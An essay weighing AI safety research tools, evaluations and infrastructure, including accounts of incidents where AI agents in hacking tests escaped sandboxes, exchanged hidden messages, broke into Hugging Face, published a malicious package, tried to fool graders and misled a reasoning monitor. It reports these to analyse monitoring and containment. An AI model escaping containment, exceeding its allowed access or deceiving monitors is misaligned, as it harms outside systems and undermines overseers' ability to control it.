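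The harms also vary by programme. One commenter, evidently Habryka, expects some capacity building to be extremely good and some extremely bad, and thinks he can usually tell which in advance. He asks whether a programme mainly puts people in positions that reward building more powerful AI or gaining power for themselves, or in positions that reward helping others understand what is happening. By this test, a fellowship that leads mostly to jobs at AI companies would need closer scrutiny than one that trains journalists. Bergal likewise recommends judging each programme by its effect on particular groups of people.

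## The case for building research tools

Neel Nanda used to work on Anthropic's interpretability team, which had its own software, Garcon, for examining the inside of a model. When he left to do independent research, he found plenty of public software for running and training language models, but very little for studying how they work, so he wrote a library called TransformerLens. It now works with more than 9,000 open models, and other people maintain it.

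The main argument for building tools is that a good software library can save time on many later papers, whereas a paper usually answers one question. The value of the time saved depends on how many researchers use the tool, how much of their week it affects and what they would have used without it.

### How a tool raises output

In *Transformer Lens*, an early version of the library's documentation, Nanda wrote that he wanted as little time as possible between thinking of an experiment and seeing the result. According to a BlueDot guide for software engineers, the library's standard functions let researchers do in minutes what would otherwise take hours of custom coding. Speed also affects which ideas people try. A researcher will run only the tests she expects to work if each takes a day, but she can try twenty unlikely ideas in a morning if each takes a minute.

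Tools also let beginners start with less skill. Someone who has never built a language model can load a small one in an online notebook and experiment on it. The ARENA course teaches interpretability through exercises that use TransformerLens, so the library also helps train beginners.

A shared tool also makes results easier to compare and repeat. Two teams that each write their own version of a test may word the questions or score the answers differently, and then nobody can tell whether their results differ because of the models or the code. If both use the same framework, a third team can rerun the test on next year's model.

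### Software for looking inside models

TransformerLens gives a researcher access to a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. She can save any of them, then change or delete some and run the model again. If deleting one component's output stops the model from repeating a name from earlier in the sentence, that component probably helped to carry the name.

The library's gallery lists eight research projects that used the library, along with some examples from users. Nanda is an author of five of the projects. The other three include a method for automatically finding circuits, the groups of components behind a particular behaviour. The gallery may not be complete, but it suggests that Nanda gave up less research to write the library than one might think, since he needed it for his own work.

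Keeping such a library useful takes a lot of work. For years its maintainers had to rewrite every new type of model to fit a single design. Larson (2026) admits in *TransformerLens 3.0* that support for new models lagged behind the field and that requests for specific models piled up. The new version leaves each model as it is and puts a common interface around it, which let the maintainers expand support from roughly two dozen model families to 48 architectures. The change took more than a year, during which the main maintainer had to step back and Larson took over. He intends to remove the old way of loading models in the next major version, so some researchers will have to rewrite code that works today.

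An easy interface is little help if the model doesn't fit on the researcher's computer. NNsight addresses this by separating the experiment from the machine that runs it. In one demonstration in *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) increased the activation of three neurons in a model with eight billion parameters. Given the words "The truth is the", the altered model answered "lie". The edit took six lines of code in PyTorch, the standard library for such work, and three in NNsight, a trivial saving. But by adding one short instruction, the researcher can send the same experiment to NDIF, a shared service that keeps very large models loaded for many users at once. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory, spread over several machines, to run at all. Without NDIF, many academics could not study a model that large. NDIF lists 32 papers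 that have used it.

Other tools make one group's method available to everyone. In May 2025 Anthropic released a library for circuit tracing, a method its researchers had recently developed. The library produces an attribution graph, which Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes as partly revealing the steps a model took to reach a particular output. The graph links the words of the prompt to possible next words through "features", patterns inside the model that ideally match recognisable concepts. The strength of a link from one feature to another is the first feature's activity multiplied by its effect on the second. Anyone can generate and share a graph in a browser on Neuronpedia, a website whose team integrated the library. Researchers can test an explanation by changing a feature and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

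Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote this library as participants in Anthropic's fellowship, so a training programme produced the tool. Anthropic gave no adoption figures, but other researchers have taken up the work. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses Hanna and colleagues' adaptation of the method on a model that handles images as well as text. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) calls the library the open-source reference implementation and adds a way to sort a graph's features into groups that Neuronpedia can display. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the same task and tests the results on 15 graphs from Hanna and colleagues.

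### A common framework for testing models

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses Inspect for many of its tests of advanced models and made it public in May 2024. A researcher can use it to set up a multi-step test, run it on several models, score the answers and keep a detailed log. A companion collection has more than 200 ready-made evaluations, and more than 240 people have contributed to the main code.

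Apollo's experience is the best evidence of Inspect's value because Apollo already had its own framework. After a three-month trial of Inspect, it abandoned that framework, citing "features which would take us months to build ourselves". One was secure sandboxes, where an AI agent can run code without affecting anything outside. Sandboxes are also useful outside research, for containing agents in everyday use. Apollo now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect, and METR has built its evaluation platform on it. AISI chose these examples to advertise its work, but an organisation is unlikely to abandon its own software without good reason.

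Until Apollo's decision, at least two teams had been writing and repairing software for the same purpose. Every evaluation group that starts with Inspect avoids duplicating that work, and this helps a new group of five people more than an established one with engineers to spare.

### What download counts leave out

Pepy's *inspect-ai*, an online count, records 115.5 million downloads of Inspect, including 3.7 million in a 30-day period. That 30-day figure would be about 3,700 downloads for each of the thousand or so people who work full-time in the field, so most must come from machines. Many software projects reinstall everything they depend on whenever someone changes the code, and Pepy includes this automated traffic. Its breakdown by version also implies about 24 million downloads over the latest quarter, far more than three times the figure for the last 30 days. Somebody probably switched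 off a few automated jobs, since it is hard to believe that most of Inspect's users left within a few weeks.

The other libraries have much smaller counts. depscope's *transformer-lens* gives 19,350 downloads a week, and depscope's *nnsight* gave 6,807 in March 2026. Inspect's recent rate is about 45 times that of TransformerLens, but this doesn't make it 45 times as useful, or even as popular. *PyPI in the face*, a talk about these statistics, warns that Pepy's numbers are inflated compared with another counter's. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* explains that copies stored on users' own machines lower the counts, that unofficial mirrors can raise or lower them, and that a popular package isn't necessarily a good one.

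Even a perfect count of users would leave out what they would have done without the tools, which matters most here. The same is true of a count of NDIF's 32 papers. Some would have been impossible without NDIF, and others would have appeared a month later or used a smaller model.

The alternative to a tool is often another tool. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a second library for producing attribution graphs, and its makers thank Coefficient Giving, among others, for support. In August 2026 Neuronpedia announced an "interp-engine" that it describes in *The Residual Stream* as fast, standardised and easy to use. Anyone who builds another interpretability library today has to compare it with these, whereas Nanda had almost no existing libraries to consider.

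### Counting the gain

A simple formula brings these considerations together:

yearly gain = *N* × *a* × [1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) − 1]

Here *N* is the number of researchers who could use the tool, and *a* is the share of them who adopt it. The tool affects a fraction *f* of an adopter's working time and makes that part of the work *s* times as fast. The answer is in research-years, where one research-year is the work one researcher does in a year without the tool.

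Suppose 100 of 200 researchers adopt a tool that doubles the speed of work that used to take 30% of their time. What took an adopter a year now takes 0.7 + 0.3/2 = 0.85 of a year, so each adopter does 1/0.85, or about 1.176, times as much in a year as before. Across 100 adopters, the gain is about 17.6 research-years every year.

But suppose the same people would otherwise have used a rival tool that makes the work 1.6 times as fast. The rival would have given them about 12.7 research-years, more than two-thirds of this tool's apparent benefit, so this tool adds only about 5.0.

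Making a tool ever faster has a limit, because it does nothing for the other 70% of the work:

| Speed-up of the affected work | Time needed for a former year's work | Research-years gained each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 0.89 years | 12.7 |
| 2 times | 0.85 years | 17.6 |
| 4 times | 0.78 years | 29.0 |
| 10 times | 0.73 years | 37.0 |
| No limit | 0.70 years | 42.9 |

Each adopter's gain is capped at *f*/(1 − *f*), which is 43% in this case, so a toolmaker can often do more by winning users than by improving performance. If all 200 researchers used a tool that doubled their speed on the work it helps with, they would gain 35.3 research-years. That is more than they would gain if only half of them used a tool that made the same work four times as fast. This is a good reason to spend time on documentation and tutorials, which engineers tend to find less interesting than speed.

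The time spent building and maintaining the tool must be weighed against these gains. Suppose the tool takes two engineer-years to build and one a year to maintain, and people use it for five years. That is seven engineer-years for a gain of about 88 research-years if there was no alternative, or 25 if there was a rival tool. If the engineers could have done equally good research themselves, the multiplier is 12.6 in the first case and 3.6 in the second. The 100 adopters also lose about two research-years between them if each spends a week learning the tool. If the rival catches up after one year, the users' gain is 5.0 research-years, or about three after subtracting the time lost to switching, which only just covers the three engineer-years spent on the tool by then.

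The inputs to this example are invented, and *f* and *s* are hard to measure. The formula also doesn't cover tools like NDIF, which make some experiments possible rather than faster. Its most doubtful assumption is that a researcher who saves time will spend all of it on equally valuable research.

### When engineers were the shortage

In November 2021 Andy Jones, who worked at Anthropic, claimed in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* that the company's safety work was "limited by a shortage of great engineers". Before large language models, he wrote, people who worried about advanced AI could mostly only theorise. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, let them run experiments on a system that might already have some of the problems they expected in later ones. But such an experiment required a lot of custom software, sometimes millions of lines, and few people in AI safety had learned to write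 it.

Jones also thought that the line between engineers and researchers was disappearing. Researchers used to make a rough prototype and hand it to engineers to clean up, but now the prototype itself needed serious engineering. He pointed out that the GPT-3 paper's first two authors were engineers, and that one of Anthropic's purest researchers had just spent a week rewriting a protocol that lets computers call on each other.

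This was a job advertisement by an employee of a young company, though Jones said that several other safety organisations felt the same. It is also an argument for hiring engineers, which isn't quite the same as arguing for shared tools. An engineer who writes software for one laboratory's experiments helps the few dozen people who work there. In the formula, *N* is small, although *f* may be very large.

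In its more recent advice, BlueDot still assumes that AI safety needs excellent software engineers. It suggests that they scale up promising experiments, build tools for researchers or contribute to the research itself, and it says that the mix of engineering and machine learning in a job varies widely by organisation. It also mentions software that helps AI systems carry out research tasks. The biggest change since 2021 is in how much work it takes to write code. Larson is working on a way for Claude to draft the adapters that connect TransformerLens to new models, a job that used to take a skilled volunteer considerable effort. If code becomes easy to write, a tool will take less work to build, but so will competing tools, and researchers can more easily make do with something an AI wrote for them that afternoon.

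### When faster work only moves the queue

Software companies have already tested what happens when one part of a job becomes much faster. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told his engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year. The measure was merged pull requests, the batches of code changes that a colleague approves before they enter the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools, and accounted for general trends by using colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months.

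Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with practice. The company reached its target in the tenth month. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, automated review came to cover more of them than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved code without comment. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, so quality may not have suffered. But developers chose when to adopt the tools, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, and the company's count of the extra code did not account for the change in who was checking it.

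Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a larger gap between effort and results. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers who used the full range of AI tools made 180% more commits, the sets of changes that programmers record as they work. They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases. Across four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps did not.

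Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human work that still has to follow the writing of code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI speeds up and the human effort that comes next, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for missing human effort. If the two inputs count equally at the start, output is

*Y* = [½*x*⁻³ + ½*h*⁻³]^(−1/3)

where *x* is the code and *h* is the human effort, both equal to 1 at first. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. With unlimited code, output rises by 26% and then stops.

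Some evidence is more encouraging. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three experiments in which companies gave a random selection of their developers an AI assistant. Across 4,867 developers, those who used it completed 26% more tasks, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. Less experienced developers gained more, which fits the idea that tools help newcomers most. But a completed task is closer to a commit than to a product people use. He et al. also cite a field study in which AI tools made experienced open-source developers 19% slower.

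A tool may help a researcher run twice as many experiments, but someone still has to decide which results are real, a colleague has to check them, and an AI company has to act on them. The formula assumes that she can move her saved hours to these later stages, but the tool doesn't give her more of anyone else's time. If only half of the saved time turns into findings that somebody checks and uses, the gain over the rival tool falls from 5.0 research-years a year to 2.5. The tool takes 1.4 engineer-years a year, so it is still worth building, but not by much.

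Circuit tracing seems to have run into this problem quickly. Once the library could draw the graphs, reading them became the slow part. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* relied on human experts to get from a graph to a final circuit, and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* describes annotation as labour-intensive. Researchers responded by automating that step too. A toolmaker can learn from this to look for the step where work is piling up, since speeding up an earlier step only adds to the backlog. Inspect does well by this measure, because its logs and standard tests make results easier to check as well as to produce.

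### Evidence from shared resources in biology

AI safety has no good study of whether a shared tool caused more research, but biology has one for a comparable kind of resource. When biologists publish work on a new cell line or microbe, others need the material itself to build on that work. Biological resource centres store these materials, certify them and send them to other laboratories. Simply checking whether papers get more citations when a centre holds their materials could overstate the centres' value, because scientists may be more likely to deposit the most important materials, and those papers would have been cited often anyway.

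Furman and Stern (2011), in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, addressed this problem by studying materials that reached a centre years after the original paper, often for reasons unrelated to their quality. They compared a paper's citations before and after the deposit with those of similar papers over the same period. Selection explained part of the advantage, but deposit in a centre also increased citations, and this effect grew over time.

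The growth over time favours tools, because an evaluation one year after a release would miss much of the benefit. Stern told MIT News that making materials available also improves the "precision and clarity" of later results, which is close to the argument for shared tests. The analogy is imperfect, because a scientist who can't get a cell line may be unable to do the experiment, while a programmer who dislikes a library can write another. A resource centre also vouches for what it sends out, and nobody vouches for most research software.

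Someone could run a similar test on TransformerLens, which would be far more informative than another count of downloads. Version 3.0 added support for many types of model at once, and the timing depended more on the new design than on sudden interest in any particular model. If researchers then publish more about those models than about similar ones that still lack support, the library is a likely cause.

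### Tools influence what people study

People tend to do what their tools make easy. If a library supports small, old models, researchers will study those, and what they learn may not apply to the systems that could do serious harm. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined the largest open model in each of 184 interpretability papers. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that score below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, although much better open models were available. The team suspects that engineering difficulties are part of the reason.

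Tools weren't necessarily the cause. Small models need little computing power, and Nanda says one attraction of the field is that people can use them to work on important problems. Without TransformerLens, some of these researchers might have studied no model at all. Still, the danger is real, and a small shift towards less valuable questions can cancel the benefit. In the worked example, an adopter gets through about 1.176 times as much work. If the tool also draws her towards questions that are 15% less valuable, the total value of her work stays the same.

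Circuit tracing carries a similar risk. The method works on a simplified copy of the model in which attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words matter, stays fixed. The graphs it produces can therefore leave out why the model attended to one word rather than another. Several groups have built software on these graphs, and all of it will lose value if the graphs turn out to be misleading.

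Defenders of tools can reply that narrow tools can be broadened. NDIF's makers built it because they noticed that researchers were avoiding large models, and Larson wants TransformerLens to close the gap between the models it supports and "models people want to study". In April 2026, less than a year after the original library came out, Neuronpedia published a version of circuit tracing that deals with attention. This reply is convincing where the makers stay close to researchers and keep improving the tool, but less convincing where people still use a library that has lost its maintainer.

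### Tools help capabilities research too

Anyone can use an open-source tool, including people trying to make AI more powerful. AISI describes Inspect as a toolkit for evaluating what advanced models can do, and its collection of tests covers coding and reasoning. A company that wants its next model to write better code needs that kind of measurement. Interpretability tools could also help make AI more powerful, since someone who understands how a model solves a problem may see how to make it solve harder ones.

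A partial answer is that the largest AI companies need public tools less than others do. Anthropic already had Garcon when Nanda wrote TransformerLens to let people outside such companies do the same kind of research. If capabilities teams already have good software, a public version mostly helps people who don't. But this applies less to start-ups, which have as much reason as Apollo had to avoid spending months building their own.

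The earlier comparison for recruits also applies to tools. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and 100 of the safety researchers adopt a tool that saves every user the same amount of time. Safety research then gains ground on capabilities research if fewer than 1,000 capabilities researchers adopt the tool too. As with recruits, this relative gain won't reassure someone who mainly wants more time to prepare.

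Download counts can't settle the matter, because they don't show what users are working on. But a toolmaker can make a sensible guess, before starting, about who will find a tool most useful. Software that tests whether a model deceives its developers is more useful to safety researchers than to anyone else. A faster way to run models on many chips at once is useful to everybody, and probably most useful to the companies with the most chips.

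## Infrastructure that reduces risk without passing through research

TransformerLens and similar tools lower the risk from AI only if a researcher finds something out with them and somebody acts on the finding. Other infrastructure lowers risk directly. If an engineer cuts a test environment off from the internet, an AI agent inside it can't attack outside computers, whether or not anyone learns anything about the agent. Work like this reduces risk in fewer steps than research does, but it doesn't necessarily reduce it more.

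AI companies do this work by building secure environments for testing models and monitoring what happens inside them. Governments and independent groups do it by testing models before release. Some developers also make tools that help people reason, forecast or reach agreements.

| Infrastructure | How it lowers risk | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Secure environments and monitoring | A barrier blocks a harmful action, or an alert leads someone to stop it | The safeguard doesn't cover that activity, or nobody acts on the alert |
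| Testing before release | A tester finds a weakness, and the developer repairs it or holds the model back | The test misses the weakness, or the developer ignores the result |
| Tools for reasoning and coordination | Decision-makers use the tool, make a better choice and carry it out | People with power don't use the tool, or use it to do harm |

### Secure environments inside AI companies

The hack of Hugging Face in July 2026 began as a safety test. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could break into software, and had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and stay off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found flaws in a service they shared, used it to exchange messages and get online, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's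 systems while looking for answers to the test. OpenAI noticed on 19 July, six days after the main intrusion ended.

OpenAI already had software that could have raised the alarm by monitoring a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works. Before the incident, the software covered many training runs and most of the company's internal coding, but not these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, since the company has improved its monitoring knowing what happened. Still, the main gap in July was coverage, and extending an existing monitor to more activities is engineering work.

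Monitoring also needs people who respond to it. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and also found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to the evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop. When a related security problem came up on 5 July, the leaders handling it didn't know how significant the agents' messages were. Axios, in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

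OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists many other changes. The company is restricting outgoing connections across its research systems and running high-risk code in isolated virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls. It is also building software that lets staff shut down a whole class of evaluations at once. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

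Anthropic's incidents had a simpler cause. A misconfiguration gave Claude models internet access while they were taking an outside partner's hacking tests, although they had been told in their prompts that they had none. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July and later found a fourth, from January. In the one that most concerned Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

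Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has since built a classifier, a program that recognises suspicious behaviour. When a model tries to escape, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also asks outside testers to check that the environment is sealed before every evaluation. Prompts should instruct the model, for example with "You should not access the internet", rather than describe the environment in a way that could turn out to be false.

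Testers should also confirm that each task has a solution, because an agent that can't solve a task legitimately may look for another way. According to OpenAI, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Removing the impossible tasks might have prevented much of the trouble with only ordinary quality control. Removing every unsolved task would go too far, though, because a test that models can always pass doesn't reveal the limits of their ability.

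Faulty tasks do more lasting damage in training, because a model that can earn a reward by cheating may learn to cheat. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped changing its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system behind them, and found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, much as OpenAI's staff underestimated theirs.

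Anthropic tested the effect of such faults by training a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The company's public models all misbehaved less in the same simulations. The difference is good evidence that repairing training environments can change how a model behaves, without any new discovery about alignment. It doesn't show how much the April repairs helped, because the experiment concentrated faults that are normally scattered among many sound environments.

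### Testing by governments and outside groups

A developer can act immediately on what it learns about a model from a test before release. In its voluntary commitments, Anthropic names three outside organisations that have tested its models: METR, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and AISI, the UK institute behind Inspect.

The two government institutes also test the safeguards around Anthropic's models. If they find a way past a safeguard, the company can fix the weakness before someone dangerous finds it. Anthropic says that their work has "materially improved the security of our systems". Anthropic is praising its own partners here, but it is also best placed to know what it repaired.

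Outsiders can also notice what a company has overlooked. US Rep. Casar's office wrote to Anthropic that the earliest incident it had disclosed went undetected for about three months. Anthropic had started reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its own failure, and Casar's office argued that nothing suggests Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the problem. Anthropic later found another incident that had gone unnoticed for even longer, from January to August. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other incident as serious.

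One company's disclosure therefore led another to discover its own incidents. A body that collected reports from all developers and passed on the lessons could make this routine. Someone running it would need to understand the incidents well, but wouldn't have to produce new research.

But testing also creates risks. The same outside partner built the tests in all four of Anthropic's incidents. AISI has also reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after testers deliberately gave it access. Anthropic says that hacking tests are especially likely to produce such behaviour because they reward persistence and testers run them many thousands of times. A new evaluation group that can't secure its test environment may add more risk than it removes.

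Even a good evaluator usually depends on the developer to act on the results. If the tests reveal a serious danger and the company releases the model anyway, the evaluator has achieved little, unless publicity or a regulator leads the company to reverse its decision. People who help governments gain the skill to test models and the power to act on what they find may therefore do more good than people who only improve the tests.

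### Tools for reasoning and coordination

Some people doubt that research matters much even in the long run. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* claims that very little of the impact of people in AI safety comes from their research. They think that most of it comes from helping people understand what is happening with AI, what is at stake and what could reduce the risk, and that another large part could come from tools and AI systems that help countries, companies or politicians coordinate.

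The same commenter thinks most current alignment work is useless, but doesn't base the argument on this because they think most work in any field is useless. They still think some technical research is worth quite a lot of investment. The comment offers no measurements, so it is best read as an experienced person's judgement about where to look for impact. Another commenter replied that newcomers who can't contribute to research get less help from mentors, though this matters less in policy and communications.

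Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) makes a more detailed case for tools. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, and Cotton-Barratt, who had earlier called for more Phase 2 work, is a co-author. The recommended tools include AI systems that forecast new technologies, check facts, help negotiators find better agreements, and verify compliance with treaties.

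Verification is the clearest example of a tool that doesn't depend on a research finding about AI safety. Suppose two AI companies would both slow down if each could be sure that the other had done so. Neither trusts the other's word or will let the other's inspectors see its secrets. An AI inspector could make an agreement possible if both companies trusted it to report violations and nothing else. The companies would then have more time for safety work, even if nobody had learned anything new about alignment.

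Forethought accepts that companies will eventually build most valuable tools anyway. It expects that extra effort could bring forward the obviously profitable ones by only a few weeks or months, but others by many months or years. Even a small gain could matter if it means a tool arrives before the danger it addresses. Suppose a dangerous capability arrives in 24 months and the tool for dealing with it in 26. Finishing the tool three months sooner would make it available a month before the capability arrives. If the tool were due in 36 months, the same speedup would still leave the world exposed for nine months.

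On this basis, Forethought suggests that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should now focus on speeding up useful AI applications, and that the share could easily pass half later. These figures are judgements rather than calculations. They cover the automation of safety research, which depends on findings, as well as tools for reasoning and coordination.

Getting the right people to use such tools may be harder than building them. A government won't rely on an AI forecaster during a crisis unless officials already trust it, so Forethought recommends working on trust and ease of use as well as the technology. Its later *AI tools for strategic awareness* introduces design sketches for tools that would help people see their situation more accurately, and encourages others to build them. These tools would still have to be built, trusted and used before they could improve decisions.

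Research can help start this kind of work. Forethought credits its own research with the creation of the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund, a venture capital firm founded by Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. If that is right, the research led an investor to fund companies that may now build things researchers would never have built themselves.

Ought, a nonprofit that developed the research assistant Elicit, argued in 2022 that AI safety needed product managers, designers and web developers to find out whether ideas for safer AI worked for real users. Ought wanted AI systems to break hard questions into small steps that people could inspect. But users also liked short, simple answers, and Ought recognised that trying to make the product popular could leave it useful but do little for safety.

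Elicit became a separate company in 2023, and researchers still use it to find and summarise papers. The product clearly met a need, but that is weak evidence that it lowered the risk from AI, since a better research assistant helps people in every field, including those making AI more powerful. A reader of Ought's original argument had warned that product builders would be useful only if there was a safety idea worth building at scale.

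Tools that help people cooperate can also help people who would misuse them. Forethought warns that they could let a small group seize and keep power, or let one side extort another with believable threats. An agreement that nobody can break could also commit humanity to a bad choice. Developers therefore have to think about who will use a tool as well as how well it works.

### How far safeguards depend on research

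Engineers can install a classifier or monitor a chain of thought only because researchers worked out how to do it, which is a fair argument for research. But once a good method exists, the next person may do more by putting it to use than by looking for another.

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic support this reply, because each company already had a safeguard and hadn't applied it everywhere. When OpenAI later repeated its evaluation with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic introduced classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025 but didn't run them on contractors' conversations until April 2026.

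Existing methods don't solve every problem, though. Anthropic checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught them. But a monitor that reviews the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning repeatedly described the environment as a simulation and the monitor treated this as true.

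Such shared mistakes limit how much extra safeguards help. If each of two safeguards misses 10% of harmful actions and their failures are unrelated, both will miss only 1%. But if the same misleading explanation defeats both, the second adds nothing and they still miss 10%. OpenAI's technical report likewise calls for controls that are independent of one another. An engineer can add another safeguard, but finding out whether it is independent of the others may take research.

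### Whether companies would build them anyway

AI companies have strong reasons to protect themselves, so a talented engineer who joins a security team may only do work that a colleague would have done anyway. In April 2026, months before it disclosed any incidents, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. OpenAI also moved staff to safety and security after the Hugging Face attack, and paused some of its training.

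Yet Anthropic admits that its effort in April missed evaluations, "above all" those run by outside partners. A company has an obvious interest in protecting its customers and its own secrets, but less reason to worry about strangers whom an internal test might harm, at least until the harm becomes public. Security work can also slow a company down. OpenAI says its response brought "significant cost and delays to frontier research", which a company facing close competition may not accept unless an incident has alarmed it.

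If the company will act eventually, what a person adds is mainly time:

incidents prevented = incidents per year × years brought forward × share the safeguard stops

Suppose a company would have two serious incidents a year, and a new monitor would stop 80% of them. Someone who gets the monitor running three months early prevents 0.4 incidents on average, compared with about 0.03 for someone who gets it running a week early. These numbers are invented, but they show why it is better to work on a gap the company hasn't noticed than on one it is already rushing to close.

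Such gaps also exist outside the largest companies. Checking the partner's environments for an open connection could have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents. A small testing group has less money and fewer security specialists than Anthropic, so one more good engineer may make a greater difference there.

### Guarding against the wrong failure

A safeguard can work as intended and still miss the danger. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal that its models might misbehave so seriously. They had never included a hacking exercise that had no solution within the rules and gave mixed signs about whether the setting was real, so building more tests of the same kind would not have helped. The company has added such an exercise but expects that other gaps remain.

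Defenders of infrastructure can answer that some safeguards work whatever causes the failure. A sealed environment confines a model whether it misunderstands its instructions or tries to cheat. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, though it doesn't fully understand why the models acted as they did.

This is a good reply for simple mistakes, but it weakens as models improve. OpenAI had tested its isolated environment, and the agents still got out by finding flaws nobody knew about. And nobody can seal off a model whose job is to use the internet. Anthropic calls secure infrastructure "only one of several necessary layers of defense", and says Claude should behave well when the other layers fail.

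Current monitors have also had their successes in fairly easy cases. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had tried to hide its actions, and OpenAI's agents wrote openly about their plans, even when trying to fool the automated graders. A model whose chain of thought concealed its intentions could be much harder to catch, and having more engineers install today's monitors wouldn't necessarily help.

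## Counterfactuals, shared credit and long chains of impact

An engineer who gets a monitor running three months early has added three months of protection. Somebody recruited her, and somebody else paid for the course where she learned about AI safety, but their contributions are hard to measure. She might have found the job without them, and other programmes may have helped her too. People in effective altruism debated both problems well before AI safety had many programmes to evaluate.

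### How a chain of impact can fail

Wildeford's warning about a "meta trap" describes a plan similar to one he had once funded. A donor pays someone to find volunteer mentors, who advise new student groups. The groups recruit members, who later earn money and give it to effective charities. By Wildeford's count, the plan is five steps away from helping anyone. The groups might never get started, or might fail to persuade people to donate. The volunteers might also advise the groups no better than the paid employee would have.

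If a plan has five steps and each has an 80% chance of working, all five work only 33% of the time. But if success would achieve ten times as much as a direct donation, the plan still achieves 3.3 times as much on average. Wildeford advised examining a plan more closely the further it is from its final effect.

Shah, who ran a student group and helped to coordinate others, thought that total failure was less likely than this arithmetic implies, because many meta organisations help lots of projects at once. If a training programme places people in twenty research teams, it would be very surprising for all twenty to achieve nothing. He also wasn't worried about a real "Club Club", since almost every chain ends in some useful project. The greater danger is that the programme adds too little to justify its cost and nobody notices.

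Overestimates multiply along a chain of organisations, which is one reason a large error might go unnoticed. If four organisations each overstate their own effect by 30%, the estimate of the final result is almost three times too high. The errors at different levels are probably in the same direction, because the people who start meta organisations are the most likely to believe in them. An organisation can avoid compounding these errors by reporting only its effect on the next one down, since that figure contains only its own error.

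People can also start pursuing a target instead of the aim it was meant to serve. Shah imagined a team that supports student groups and measures its success by how many groups are large. The groups count how many students pledge to donate, so they attract people with free food and press them to sign. The numbers go up, although many of the students soon drop out. Shah didn't think things were this bad, but he thought some groups had sacrificed the quality of pledges for quantity. An AI safety fellowship that counted job placements could likewise steer people towards whichever jobs were easiest to get. Programmes may also count changes that never happen. HIP, a careers programme, recently removed a small number of career changes from its records because they had not happened.

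### The next dollar

Shah worried most about the difference between average and marginal impact. A charity that hands out bed nets will spend its next dollar on more bed nets, but a meta organisation usually runs several activities of very different value, and an extra dollar tends to go to the weakest of them. When he wrote, Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give away a tenth of their income, claimed to raise an average of $104 for every dollar it spent, or $6 on pessimistic assumptions. Shah said he wouldn't be surprised if, on the pessimistic assumptions, the next dollar spent raised less than a dollar.

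Published multipliers can change a lot when the method changes. For 2023 and 2024, *Giving multiplier of Giving What We Can* estimates a multiplier between 8.3 and 9.2, depending on the model, and its comparison implies that the organisation's own main method gave about 6. These differences are a good reason not to plan a career around a single published ratio, though they don't show that the organisation has become less effective since it claimed a multiplier of 104.

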